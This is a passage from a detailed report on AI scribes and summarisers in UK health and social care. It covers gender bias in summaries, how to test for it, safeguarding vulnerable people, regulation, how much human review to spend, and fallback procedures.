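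A manager who reads these summaries could well decide that the man needs more help, or needs it sooner. The study didn't test this, and a face-to-face assessment should correct some of the false impression, though Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a full correction. Some of the difference is only in wording. Gemma tended to say that a man was "unable" to do something and that a woman "requires assistance", a phrase many social workers would prefer for both.

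Llama 3's good result needs some caution because Llama 3 had also rewritten every source text, and a model may summarise its own phrasing more consistently. Rickman also cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it wrote summaries based on Wikipedia, so a model that does well on one kind of text may do badly on another.

All four models are now old, and the versions of Llama 3 and Gemma tested were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. When the study came out, Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*. Later work suggests the problem did not end with those versions. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* swapped the gender in 50 real heart patients' notes and found that the swap affected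 the accuracy of GPT-4o's diagnoses. But that study tested diagnosis rather than summaries, and GPT-4o is also out of date. A 2025 review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies of gender detected bias, mostly in even older models. A council can't tell from these studies whether its current tool is biased, so it has to test the tool.

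### A paired test for bias

Checking summaries one at a time will not reveal this kind of bias. "Health complications" accurately describes delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, so a reviewer would have little reason to object to it. The difference is also small. Across Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender, the men's averaged about 4.1 physical-health terms and the women's about 3.9, or one extra term for men in every five or six summaries.

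Comparing a council's real summaries of men with its real summaries of women doesn't settle the matter either, because the men and women may have different needs. The comparison has to use the same needs twice. A council, or several sharing the work, could do it like this:

1. Take a few hundred anonymised source texts of the kind the tool normally summarises.
2. Copy each one, change a single characteristic such as gender, and have a person confirm that nothing else has changed.
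3. Put both versions through the tool, and put the original through a second time to see how much its summaries vary by chance.
4. Replace names and pronouns in the summaries with neutral ones, so that raters can't tell the versions apart.
5. Have the raters record whether each summary includes the main needs and risks in the source.

The informative pairs are those in which only one summary includes an item. Suppose a council tests 300 pairs, and in 40 of them only one summary mentions the person's falls. The man's summary mentions them in 28 of those pairs and the woman's in 12. If the tool were unbiased, the man's and woman's summaries would be equally likely to be the one mentioning falls, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.7% of the time. The council would have good grounds to ask the supplier for an explanation and to stop using the tool for assessments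 until it got one.

Rating software needs testing before it is used. Rickman tried three programs that score the tone of a text and had to drop one because it scored the original texts differently when only the gender changed. Scores from the other two were barely correlated (0.09), so a count of missing needs is a safer measure than a tone score.

The method works for other characteristics too. Changing the name can suggest a different ethnic background, and changing the date of birth can make a person 50 instead of 85, provided the rest of the text still makes sense. For a scribe, actors with different accents can record the same script. To find out whether a difference in wording affects care, the council could show each social worker only one version of a case summary and ask how urgent the case is and how many hours of help the person needs.

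The method doesn't suit some cases, such as violence between spouses. Violence by a husband may call for a different response from violence by a wife, so a difference between the two summaries might be justified. But assumptions about men and women could also do great harm in these cases, so specialists should instead check a sample of the summaries against the recordings.

### People whose words are easily lost

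As in a clinic, a scribe may mishear residents who have a speech impairment or limited English. The Department of Health and Social Care says Swindon's tool was particularly helpful to staff whose first language isn't English. A council that surveys only its staff could therefore conclude that a scribe helps people with limited English, even if it produces worse records for residents with limited English.

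If someone's speech is hard to make out, the social worker can repeat an answer aloud and ask the person to confirm it, using a communication aid if they have one. The recording then includes a clear version of the answer. This takes longer and can feel patronising, so it is best kept for answers that affect the decision.

When a social-care conversation is interpreted, AI scribes often repeat the interpreter's mistakes, and the interpreter may be a relative who has a stake in the outcome. A son who wants his mother to move into a care home may soften her refusal without quite meaning to. The council should bring in an independent interpreter, and when an assessment concerns custody or protection, a second speaker of the language should compare the important passages with the recording.

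Children may say less, or say it differently, when they are being recorded. Some of the social workers the institute interviewed described children with bad memories of recorded police interviews, and were unsure whether a child's consent to recording meant much. The formal style of the drafts is also a problem. If a girl says "Daddy goes scary at bedtime" and the record states that her father displays aggressive behaviour in the evenings, the model has turned a child's remark into an adult's conclusion. The record should keep her exact words, with the social worker's interpretation next to them and labelled as such.

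People with dementia may not remember the conversation by the time anyone asks them to check the summary. Some people with a learning disability will agree with whatever a professional reads out. People in both groups may also describe their lives as they would like them to be. If "she says she cooks every day" is summarised as "she cooks every day", the council may decide she doesn't need meals delivered. The reviewer should check that the record shows whether each statement about what a person can do came from the person, a carer or the social worker's own observation.

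It can be wrong to record some people at all. The social workers in the institute's study firmly said they wouldn't use a scribe with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia, because it would distress that person. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, research for Social Work England, found that social workers thought consent to recording was fairly straightforward unless the person was vulnerable or lacked the mental capacity to decide. If a social worker doubts that someone understands what the recording is for, taking notes by hand is the safer choice.

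### How the person or an advocate can check a summary

Whether a social worker checks an AI-written summary matters a good deal to carers. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, gave carers in England one of three accounts of a needs assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, the social worker used an AI tool and checked the summary. The third described the use of the tool but didn't mention a check. Approval fell sharply in the third case on nearly every measure, including fairness. The checked AI version did better than handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but worse on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

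The carers read only that a social worker had checked the summary, which would be true even if the social worker had only skimmed it for two minutes. Residents could reasonably want to know what the check involved, and many could do part of the checking themselves.

The first opportunity to correct the record is at the end of the visit, when the social worker can read back the main points as a clinician would. The second is before the council makes its decision, when the person should receive a short draft in plain language, or in pictures and simple sentences if they need them. It is better to ask "Who helps you wash?" or "What happened the last time you fell?" and compare the answer with the draft than to ask "Is this right?", because it is so easy to answer yes to that.

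Anyone who can't do this alone may need an advocate. The Care Act requires councils in England to arrange an independent advocate for an adult who would have substantial difficulty taking part in an assessment and has no suitable friend or relative to help. An advocate who was at the meeting can check the summary from memory and notes, but one who wasn't needs the recording before the supplier deletes it. Advocates should begin with the errors that would harm the person most, such as the summary leaving out a need or including a risk nobody discussed.

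The social worker should correct factual errors, such as a wrong name or an invented illness. But sometimes the person will dispute a judgement. If the social worker thinks a flat is unsafe and the tenant disagrees, the record should include both views and make clear who holds each. Deleting the social worker's view whenever someone objects would make the record less reliable.

None of the studies above measured how many errors residents or advocates catch, so their check supplements the social worker's and is no reason to shorten it.

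### When sharing the draft is dangerous

A summary can put someone in danger if the wrong person reads it. If a woman tells a social worker that her husband hits her, an automatic email of the summary to an account he can open would reveal what she said. He could also overhear it if someone reads the summary aloud while he is in the next room. A controlling relative may also offer to help check the summary and then remove the disclosure of abuse.

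The system should never send drafts automatically. Before sharing one, the social worker should ask the person in private whether they want it, how they want to receive it, and whether anyone else reads their post or messages. Allegations of abuse should go in a separate section that the software leaves out of any copy for the family. Children's files need this separate section too, because a parent may ask to see them.

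If someone corrects a draft by withdrawing an allegation after a relative has seen it, the social worker should keep the original statement, add the withdrawal with its date and circumstances, and speak to the person alone. If the draft can't be shared safely with the person, a colleague of the social worker should compare the passages about risk with the recording. This avoids alerting an abuser, although the colleague lacks the person's own knowledge of what happened.

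### What regulators and professional bodies require

On 20 November 2026, the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026) jointly with the Department of Health and Social Care. It was England's first national guidance on AI to cover both children's and adults' social care. It is mainly for councils, though its principles also apply to other organisations that provide care, and it comes with a short guide for practitioners. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the principles cover governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker for children, said at the launch that organisations must take responsibility for governing the use of AI and supporting staff. This partly addresses the institute's complaint that social workers had been left to manage the risks alone.

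But the guidance is non-statutory, so it creates no new legal duties. Care providers had wanted more clarity. Six weeks earlier, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, 2026) reported a charity's call for more help in using AI safely. By then, the Department of Health and Social Care had published separate advice for providers, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026), which includes a section on tools for care planning and assessment.

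The binding requirements on individual social workers are older and more general. Islington Council's staff manual, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, notes that Social Work England's professional standards apply whether or not a social worker uses AI. In Scotland, Morgan cites the Scottish Social Services Council's code, which requires accurate and transparent records. A social worker who files a false statement therefore can't use the scribe as an excuse. Professional Social Work Magazine, published by the British Association of Social Workers, reported the institute's warning that such errors could have professional or legal consequences.

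Research that Social Work England commissioned in 2025 recommended that the regulator consider updating its standards to reflect AI. The regulator endorsed the recommendation but did not commit to particular changes. The research also suggests that rules for approved tools will cover only part of the problem. Of 155 social workers surveyed, 40% had used AI under their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without that direction. Some participants knew of people who had put personal information into public chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a social worker uses a public chatbot to write a case note, the council has no test results for the tool and may not know that AI drafted the note.

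## Matching the amount of checking to the harm

Checking summaries takes staff time away from patients and residents, so a service has to decide how much checking each kind of summary gets. A GP's note about a sore throat needs less checking than an assessment that determines whether someone keeps their home care. The decision depends on how often the tool makes critical errors, how many of them a check catches, and how much harm the missed ones would do.

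### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when the harm it prevents outweighs its cost:

error rate × detection rate × harm per error > cost of the review

The error rate here is the share of summaries with a critical error. Harm per error is the average harm an error would do if the review missed it, allowing for the chance that someone catches it later. For example, a pharmacist who would stop half of all wrong doses halves the harm per wrong dose.

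Few services can put a price on a missed allergy, but they can still use the rule by working out how much staff time it takes to catch one error and asking whether catching it is worth that time. Suppose that a review takes three minutes and catches 60% of critical errors. (All worked examples in this section use illustrative figures.) If 2% of notes contain a critical error, each review catches 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 errors on average, so staff would need about 83 reviews, or roughly four hours, to catch one. If only 0.1% of notes contain a critical error, they would need 1,667 reviews, or 83 hours.

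| Notes with a critical error | Staff time per error caught, if reviewers catch 60% | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.7 hours | 3 hours |
| 2% | 4.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 0.1% | 83 hours | 150 hours |

The last column is closer to what doctors managed in Biro and colleagues' experiment with faulty replies to patients.

Four hours is a reasonable amount of time to spend stopping almost any error that could change someone's care. Eighty-three hours is harder to defend, because the same time would cover 500 ten-minute GP appointments. It would not be worthwhile if the error only delayed a routine blood-pressure check. But suppose the errors are omitted penicillin allergies and wrong methotrexate doses, and one in ten would otherwise kill or permanently disable a patient. The service would then spend about 830 hours, or half a year of one person's work, to prevent each death or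 disability. Most hospitals would commit equivalent resources to a new alarm or an extra pharmacist for the same benefit, so they should commit them to a review.

The rule also applies to each extra minute of review. If a three-minute review catches 60% of errors and a ten-minute review catches 80%, the extra seven minutes catch only 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 more errors per note. That is 29 hours of review for each additional error, seven times as long as for each error caught in the first three minutes. A longer review may therefore suit discharge letters with several changed medicines but be wasteful for most consultation notes.

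A service seldom knows its error rate precisely. After a pilot of 100 notes without a critical error, the true rate could be 0.1% or 3%, so catching one error could take 83 hours of checking or less than three. Mukundan and colleagues suggest that when the evidence supports only a range of values, an institution should ask whether its decision would be justified across the whole range. Dropping the review would be hard to justify at 3%, so the service should keep it until a larger sample narrows the range.

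### What a second check adds

At an error rate of 2%, 10,000 notes contain 200 critical errors. A reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves 80. Suppose the service adds an automatic check that catches 30% before the reviewer sees the notes, and that the two checks are independent, meaning that the reviewer is just as likely to catch an error whether or not the software would have caught it:

- After the software: 200 × 0.70 = 140 errors left
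- After the reviewer: 140 × 0.40 = 56 errors left

The software has removed another 24 errors. At 45 cents a note, the highest price among the automatic checks described earlier, the software would cost $4,500, or about $190 for each extra error removed, plus the time staff spend on wrong flags. This is cheap compared with four hours of a doctor's time.

But the reviewer may relax because the software has already checked the note. If the reviewer then catches only 40% of the remaining errors, 140 × 0.60 = 84 errors are left, four more than without the software. In this example, the software helps only if reviewers catch at least 43% of the errors that reach them. Tests with planted errors can show whether they do, if the software is switched on during the tests.

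The two checks may also fail to be independent because they catch the same errors. Together they leave 80 errors if the software catches only those the reviewer would have caught anyway, and 20 if it catches only those the reviewer would have missed. A weaker check can therefore be the better purchase. Software that catches just 15% of errors, all of them ones the reviewer would miss, leaves 50, which is fewer than the independent check leaves with twice the detection rate. Before buying, a service should look at which errors its own reviewers miss and choose a check that is good at catching them.

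Reviewers may read more carefully if they see the flags only after finishing a first reading. None of the studies described here tested this order on clinical notes, and reviewers who know that software will check after them may still read less carefully.

### The official minimum in England

Services in England can't use the cost rule to stop reviewing an AI scribe's notes altogether. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve any output from a scribe before anyone acts on it. In separate advice on information governance, which the information regulator and the National Data Guardian helped to review, NHS England tells staff to check the notes every time they use a scribe, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review".

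The requirement doesn't specify how many minutes a review should take, what staff should compare the note with, or what share of errors they should catch. A doctor who skims 20 notes at the end of a clinic and a doctor who checks each one against the transcript can both meet the requirement. A service can therefore choose how to review notes, even if its method is poor.

Translated consultations need more checking. NHS England says that if a scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) describes this as a recommendation for more complex cases, which is a fair reading of "may". A service would do well to require this check for consent, medicines and safeguarding.

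In July 2026, NHS England and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, told boards that their contracts should let them audit the supplier and deal with changes in how the product works, including updates to its AI model. Hospitals and practices should also collect their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months, and suppliers must still follow all the rules during it. If a patient sues, the hospital or practice may be liable even if the supplier was at fault, because it can't pass on its duty of care. It may be able to recover the money from the supplier.

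### Which scribes are medical devices

Buyers may not be able to rely on a regulator having already checked the product, because sources conflict on whether AI scribes are registered as medical devices. On 31 August 2026, The Next Web reported that the MHRA had not classified AI scribes as medical devices, and that 27 of them were in use across the NHS in England. Yet the procurement notice for NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* stated that suppliers "must hold class 1 Medical Device Accreditation". If every supplier on the registry had to meet that condition, many scribes in the NHS would be registered devices.

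The dates explain most of the conflict. NHS England wrote the notice before the registry opened in January 2026, when its guidance still treated most products that summarise as devices. On 29 July the MHRA decided otherwise, and NHS England now expects suppliers to register with the MHRA only "as applicable". The law firm Bird & Bird cites the July guidance in *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, but still advises that suppliers on the registry will generally need to register their product as a device.

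Class I status was also never much of a check, because it is the lowest risk class and only devices in Class IIa or above need certification by an outside body. According to NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which listed 30 suppliers in October 2026, NHS England only checks that applications are complete, and the local organisation is responsible for all assurance.

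Some scribes used in the NHS are regulated as medical devices and others are not. Tandem Health's *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR* announced that an outside body had certified the company's scribe as a Class IIa device under EU law. The company also states, in *Best AI scribe alternatives in Europe for clinical documentation*, that more than 5,000 NHS customers use it through a product called Accurx Scribe. A buyer therefore has to ask about the particular product. Clinicians have little help in telling which scribes are devices, according to *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device*, a study of the scribes on offer to them in the UK.

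The answer depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer sells the product. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples, including these:

| Product | Medical device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|
| Summarises a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Drafts a discharge summary from the record for the clinician to review | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named in the consultation | No |
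| Summarises a consultation, but the manufacturer claims that it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Offers suggested diagnoses with the summary, under a warning that they don't replace normal diagnosis | Yes |
| Saves its transcript without review and orders tests by itself | Yes |

The first and fourth products could be the same software with different advertising. The Next Web points out that this gives suppliers a reason to market a scribe as a passive note-taker. The MHRA partly prevents this by disregarding a disclaimer if the supplier makes medical claims elsewhere, such as in a sales presentation.

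In the MHRA's examples of summarising tools that are not devices, a clinician reviews the draft. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision to leave such tools outside the device rules dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess. The experiments on reviewers support them, since doctors often missed errors even when they had time to look. But bringing every scribe back under the rules as a Class I device would change little, because the supplier would still assess its own product. Certification by an outside body would help more, but the clinic would still need to count errors itself, because even a certified scribe can perform badly with a particular clinic's patients.

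The rules could change again. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation into scribes in hospitals, according to its *Our response to the National Commission recommendations on safe adoption of AI*. The National Commission reported in September 2026. Its main conclusion, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, was that regulation should be more proportionate and should follow a product throughout its life, because AI products change quickly and perform differently in different settings.

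### Rules in the EU, the US and Australia

The EU may treat the same kind of product more strictly. Under its device regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is Class IIa or higher. Sweden's Medical Products Agency applied this rule to Tandem's scribe and found that Class I was too low, according to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe*. The company obtained its Class IIa certificate in May 2026, and the agency then closed the matter. One national regulator's decision doesn't settle the question for the whole EU, and Bristows' *New MHRA guidance on regulation of ambient voice technology AI scribes* describes continuing uncertainty about how the EU will interpret its rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so hospitals there cannot rely on the MHRA's July guidance.

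A device that needs outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings duties such as human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed those duties for medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Social care may also come under the Act because AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits or services is high-risk, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains. The duties for such stand-alone systems begin on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. A tool that scores a person's need for home care would probably fall into this category. A tool that only writes up the assessment might not, although its wording could influence the decision. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026)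 explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, because human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. In Great Britain, by contrast, review by a clinician is part of the description of a scribe that isn't regulated as a medical device.

The main US federal framework for managing AI risk, published by the standards agency NIST, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations document their assumptions, consult relevant experts and respond when someone uses a system outside the conditions it was validated for. These are good practices for a hospital that uses an AI scribe, but the framework doesn't require anyone to review a note. Since 2016, US law has also excluded software for a health facility's administrative support from the definition of a medical device.

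*Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* (Cullen, 2026) reports that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device only if it provides diagnostic advice. Cullen objects that even a transcript can contain invented statements that affect a diagnosis, and argues that the regulator is out of step with the UK. The objection is sound, but the comparison with the UK was out of date when the article appeared on 3 August, because the UK's MHRA had made a similar distinction five days earlier.

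### Four levels of checking

These rules don't cover how a ward or a social-work team should divide its checking time between routine and dangerous notes. A service could do this by sorting tasks into four levels. To choose a task's level, the team takes the harm rating from its hazard log and considers whether anyone could put the harm right and who could notice the error in time.

| Level | Severity | Reversibility | Who could notice | What staff do |
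|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Sampling only** | Nobody makes a decision about an individual from the summary | The service can simply reissue it | Any reader with access to the source | Check a random sample each month |
| **2. Full reading** | Minor or significant | Staff can put it right before it does lasting harm | The reviewer, who was present, and usually the patient or resident | List the key facts, then read and correct the whole draft |
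| **3. Check against the source** | Considerable or major, or the loss of needed care | Difficult | Mainly someone who opens the source | Do everything in level 2, confirm high-risk fields from the source, run an automatic check, and use a second reader for the most dangerous cases |
| **4. No AI draft** | Major, or the recording itself could do harm | Impossible, or too late | Probably nobody | Write the record by hand |

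The strictest answer should decide the level. If a team averaged the answers, an error that could kill someone might end up at level 2, the same as a wrong appointment time, because the patient would usually notice it.

The six tasks below show how this works:

| Task | Setting | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of anonymous survey comments for a monthly ward report | Health care | 1 |
| GP's note about a sore throat, with no change of medicines | Health care | 2 |
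| Note of a call to move a resident's day-centre visit | Social care | 2 |
| Discharge summary with changed medicines | Health care | 3 |
| Assessment of an older person's care needs | Social care | 3 |
| Child's account of possible abuse | Social care | 4 |

**Survey comments.** This summary can stay at level 1 because it doesn't go into anyone's record. Under NHS England's rule, no scribe's note about a patient could be at this level, however accurate the scribe is. If a manager starts using the summary to investigate a named nurse, it is no longer a level 1 task.

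**Sore throat.** The GP was in the room, and the patient can come back if the advice turns out to be wrong. But even this note may record an allergy, and an incorrect allergy entry can do great harm years later. The GP should confirm allergies and medicines as at level 3 and just read the rest. This takes much less work than moving the whole note up a level.

If the note gives the wrong day for a day-centre visit, the resident or the driver will probably notice. A resident with dementia may not notice and may wait outside in the cold, so the social worker should confirm that resident's date with a carer.

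The doctor who signs a discharge summary may not have treated the patient, and the patient may not know which tablets the hospital meant to stop, so only the drug chart and other original records can reveal a mistake.

**Care needs assessment.** The NHS severity scale has no rating for losing a care package, so a team that looked only at injury might rate this task level 2. A person who loses help with washing and meals can deteriorate for months before anyone reviews the decision. The social worker should check the statements about needs and risks against the recording, and the person or an advocate should see the draft before the council decides.

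The exact words of a child's account matter because the child may be unable to correct them, and a mistake could leave the child with an abuser or separate a family. NHS England lets professionals judge whether to use an AI scribe in highly sensitive conversations. People also lose exact words when they write by hand, so if the child and the law allow a recording, a person can transcribe the important passages from it. This keeps the evidence without using a model to summarise it.

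A task should move up a level for the day if it involves, for example, an interpreter, a poor recording, a change to a high-risk medicine, or a reviewer who wasn't at the meeting. A software update should also move a task up a level until the service has repeated its tests.

A service should move a task to a lower level of checking only when it has evidence about that task. Mukundan and colleagues argue that an institution needs separate grounds for each way it relies on an AI system, and that evidence from one setting or group of people may not carry over to another. A low error rate in GP notes is therefore a poor reason to relax the checks on care assessments. If the evidence turns out to be weaker than the service thought, Mukundan and colleagues propose narrowing the permitted use, gathering more evidence, withdrawing the claim, or reconsidering the decisions people have already based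 on it.

### Equal review or concentrated review

Some services will prefer to give every summary the same review. This is simple to explain and audit, and nobody has to predict where the errors will be, which is hard when something like the invented aspirin allergy could turn up in a note that looks routine. Once a service labels some notes "low risk", staff may assume those notes are not worth reading, and a team under pressure has a reason to give more and more notes that label. Equal review also seems fairer, since every patient's record gets the same care.

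The argument for concentrating the effort is that time is limited. Suppose that the 10,000 notes include 1,000 high-risk ones, which contain 80 of the 200 critical errors. The service has 500 hours for checking. It can give every note three minutes, or give the high-risk notes 12 minutes and the others two. Assume that reviewers catch 50% of errors in two minutes, 60% in three and 85% in 12:

| | Equal | Concentrated |
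|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Errors missed in high-risk notes | 32 | 12 |
| Errors missed in routine notes | 48 | 60 |
| Errors missed in total | 80 | 72 |

Concentrating the checking on the notes where errors do most harm hardly changes the total number of missed errors. Reviewers miss 20 fewer in those notes, but 12 more in notes where errors usually do less harm.

That benefit depends on 12 minutes of review catching 85% of errors. In the CARE study, reviews of more than 11 minutes found only about half of the omissions. If 12 minutes raised the detection rate only to 65%, concentrated review would miss 88 errors in total, eight more than equal review, and would catch only four more in the high-risk notes. So the extra minutes are worthwhile only if reviewers use them differently, for example to check each dose against the drug chart instead of reading the draft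 more slowly.

Sorting notes by risk can also go wrong. If software sorts them using the summaries, a summary that omits a new methotrexate prescription will look routine and get the shorter review. The service should sort by information that the summarising model did not write, such as prescribing records, interpreter bookings or the type of appointment.

The service should probably combine the two approaches, by reading every note about a person in full, as NHS England requires, and spending any further checking time on the notes and fields that could do the most harm. It should also keep sampling routine notes, because otherwise it won't find out if it has classed a dangerous task as routine.

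### Whether full checking cancels the time saved

Cullen argues that if clinicians must meticulously verify every note, "the promised productivity gains likely evaporate", and that if they don't, unreliable data will flood the health system. NHS figures make the first claim look plausible. *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (Hassey and Gooch, 2026) quotes an evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, which found that scribes saved two to three minutes per consultation and made appointments 8.2% shorter. A GP with 20 consultations a day would save 40 to 60 minutes, but spending three minutes checking each note would take 60 minutes.

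GPs may save even less, because the evaluation also covered hospitals, mental health services and ambulance teams, where encounters can be longer. In a ten-minute appointment, 8.2% is only 49 seconds, although some of the saving may come after the appointment, when the GP would otherwise be typing.

On the other hand, the clinicians in the evaluation presumably did some checking, and the reported time saving may already account for it. If so, only additional checking reduces the saving. If they spent one minute on each note, a three-minute review would add 40 minutes a day, and the GP would still save up to 20 minutes.

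The answer also depends on how long the document takes to write by hand. A GP who can type a short note in three minutes gains no time from a draft that takes three minutes to check. AI can save far more time on a care assessment. Swindon's tool reportedly saved two and a half hours of writing per assessment, so a social worker who spent an extra half-hour checking the draft against the recording would still save two hours. Councils therefore have less excuse than GP practices for a two-minute check, and the assessments that need the most checking may also be the ones where the tool frees the most time to do it.

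If proper checking takes up all the time a tool saves, the service should question whether to use it for that task, because skipping the check to save time would leave more errors in the record. The service may still have good reasons to keep the tool. The evaluation found that direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5%, which a clinic might value even if staff saved no time overall. Hassey and Gooch, one of whom stopped using his own scribe, don't dispute the figures but ask whether doctors lose moments of clinical thinking when they no longer write the note. A clinic that keeps a scribe for reasons other than time should check that those benefits are real. Healthwatch Kingston's *What do patients think about the use of AI scribes at appointments?* (2026) quotes the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, as saying that there is "very little understanding of the outcomes (what those minutes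 enable)".

Managers can also count the saved time twice, once for reviewing notes and once for extra appointments. NHS England hopes that scribes will help create capacity for additional appointments. If a GP saves 50 minutes and the practice books five more patients, no time is left to review the 25 notes. City Health Care Partnership instead protected the saved time for staff training. A service could protect time for review in the same way, and book extra appointments only in the time left.

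## Fallback when a check fails, the tool is down or an error is on file

A service that sets aside time for review also needs spare time for days when a summary is too unreliable to use or there is no summary to review. Staff can switch to a fallback quickly only if they already know what triggers it, who is in charge, how long they may wait and what to do if nobody has made a decision. The limits in this table are suggestions, except the one-month limit, which comes from NHS England.

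| Situation | Trigger | Owner | Time limit | Safe default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary fails a check | A flag or doubt that the reviewer can't settle at once | The reviewer | Before signing | Mark the field "not stated" or write it by hand |
| The tool is unavailable | No draft ten minutes after the conversation ends | The senior person on shift | Ten minutes | Write the note from a template |
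| An error is on file | Anyone reports it, including the patient or resident | The person who signed the summary, or a named deputy | Same day for warnings, one month at most for the correction | Treat the entry as unreliable |
| The whole tool is in doubt | Errors or incidents pass a limit set in advance | The Clinical Safety Officer | Same day | Stop using the tool and write by hand |

### When one summary fails a check

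A reviewer who doubts an entry, such as the invented aspirin allergy, should first listen to that part of the recording, so the software should link the field to the right moment in the audio. If the recording doesn't settle it, the reviewer can ask the patient. If the patient has gone and can't be reached, the field should read "not stated: answer inaudible".

A field marked "not stated" must never be changed to "none", because a doctor who reads "no known allergies" will assume that somebody asked and got an answer. An empty field is not much better, because the reader can't tell whether the patient has no allergies, nobody asked or the software failed. If two or three important fields in the same note fail their checks, the recording was probably poor throughout, and the clinician should write the whole note by hand.

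Staff may be tempted to press the button again until a draft passes. Suppose a recording is so bad that every draft contains a critical error, and the automatic check catches 60% of them. A single draft has a 40% chance of passing. If staff generate up to three drafts and the check catches each one independently, the chance that a faulty draft passes is:

1 − 0.60³ ≈ 0.78

A new draft is reasonable if something has changed, such as a corrected transcript. Otherwise, a person should write the failed part.

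### How much a tool should withhold

Some tools can withhold a statement when their confidence in it is low, which researchers call abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measures abstention by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Both measures are necessary because a model that withholds answers at random will give fewer wrong ones without being any better at identifying which answers are wrong.

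Withholding summaries lowers the error rate only if the withheld ones are more likely to contain errors. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 summaries and 50 contain a critical error. If it withholds 200 at random, about 40 of the 800 that reach staff will contain an error, so the rate is still 5%. If the tool has a useful signal of its own uncertainty, the 200 it withholds might include 30 of the 50 faulty summaries, leaving 20 in the other 800, or 2.5%. Staff would then have to write 200 summaries by hand. At six minutes each, that is 20 hours, or 40 minutes for each error avoided.

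*From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested one such signal on summaries of medical conversations and X-ray reports. As a language model writes each word, it gives numerical weights to different parts of the source. A summary sentence probably comes from a particular passage if its weights concentrate there, but may have no basis in the source if they are spread thinly. In one example, the sentence with the weakest link to the source described advice to investigate further that the doctor had never given.

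The method worked well with a small model trained on medical data. The last two columns below are calculated from the study's percentages:

| Share of statements kept | Share of kept statements that are sound | Sound statements kept, per 100 written | Faulty statements kept, per 100 written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61.7% | 62 | 38 |
| 80% | 72.6% | 58 | 22 |
| 60% | 76.8% | 46 | 14 |
| 40% | 80.4% | 32 | 8 |

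About 16 of the first 20 statements withheld were faulty, so removing them was well worth losing the other four or so. About 12 of the next 20 were sound, so withholding those mostly removed good text. With a general-purpose model, the signal was much weaker, and the share of sound statements rose only from 62.2% to about 65%.

These models made far more errors than a good scribe should, even allowing for the study counting partly supported statements as faulty. If only two statements in 100 are wrong, a tool that withholds 20 must remove at least 18 sound ones. A service with an accurate tool should therefore withhold very little. The study also used a language model to decide which statements were sound, and the researchers checked only 100 of its judgements by hand.

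Withholding a statement can create an omission, which both reviewers and software are poor at noticing. Yan and colleagues suggest showing doubtful sentences to the clinician with a coloured background or warning icon. This is safer than deleting them because the clinician can see that something needs attention.

A less drastic option is to make a doubtful statement vaguer, which *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) tests on general factual text. In a clinical note, "takes a tablet for period pain" would be safer than naming the wrong drug, but vagueness is no use in a dose field. The paper also tests two other methods with a threshold of 10, 50 or 90 in their prompts. The results hardly differed, so a service shouldn't assume that an instruction to "include only what you are 90% sure of" will work.

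A better approach is to allow "not stated" as an answer in every important field. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Abstain* that even very accurate models often fail to abstain on medical questions when they are uncertain. Giving the models an explicit option to abstain helped, while using larger models or more elaborate prompts made little difference. The test used multiple-choice questions, but a template with fixed fields is fairly similar.

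### When the tool is down

NHS England gives 99.9% availability as an example of what a contract for a scribe might promise. That would allow almost nine hours of downtime over the 8,760 hours in a year. If outages fell at random around the clock, a clinic open 50 hours a week would lose fewer than three working hours a year on average, but all nine hours could also fall on a single working day.

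If a service writes 200 notes a day and each takes six minutes by hand, a day without the tool requires 20 hours of staff time. If staff normally spend three minutes checking each AI draft, the outage adds ten hours of work, or one hour each for ten clinicians. Most teams could absorb that for a day, but probably not for a week.

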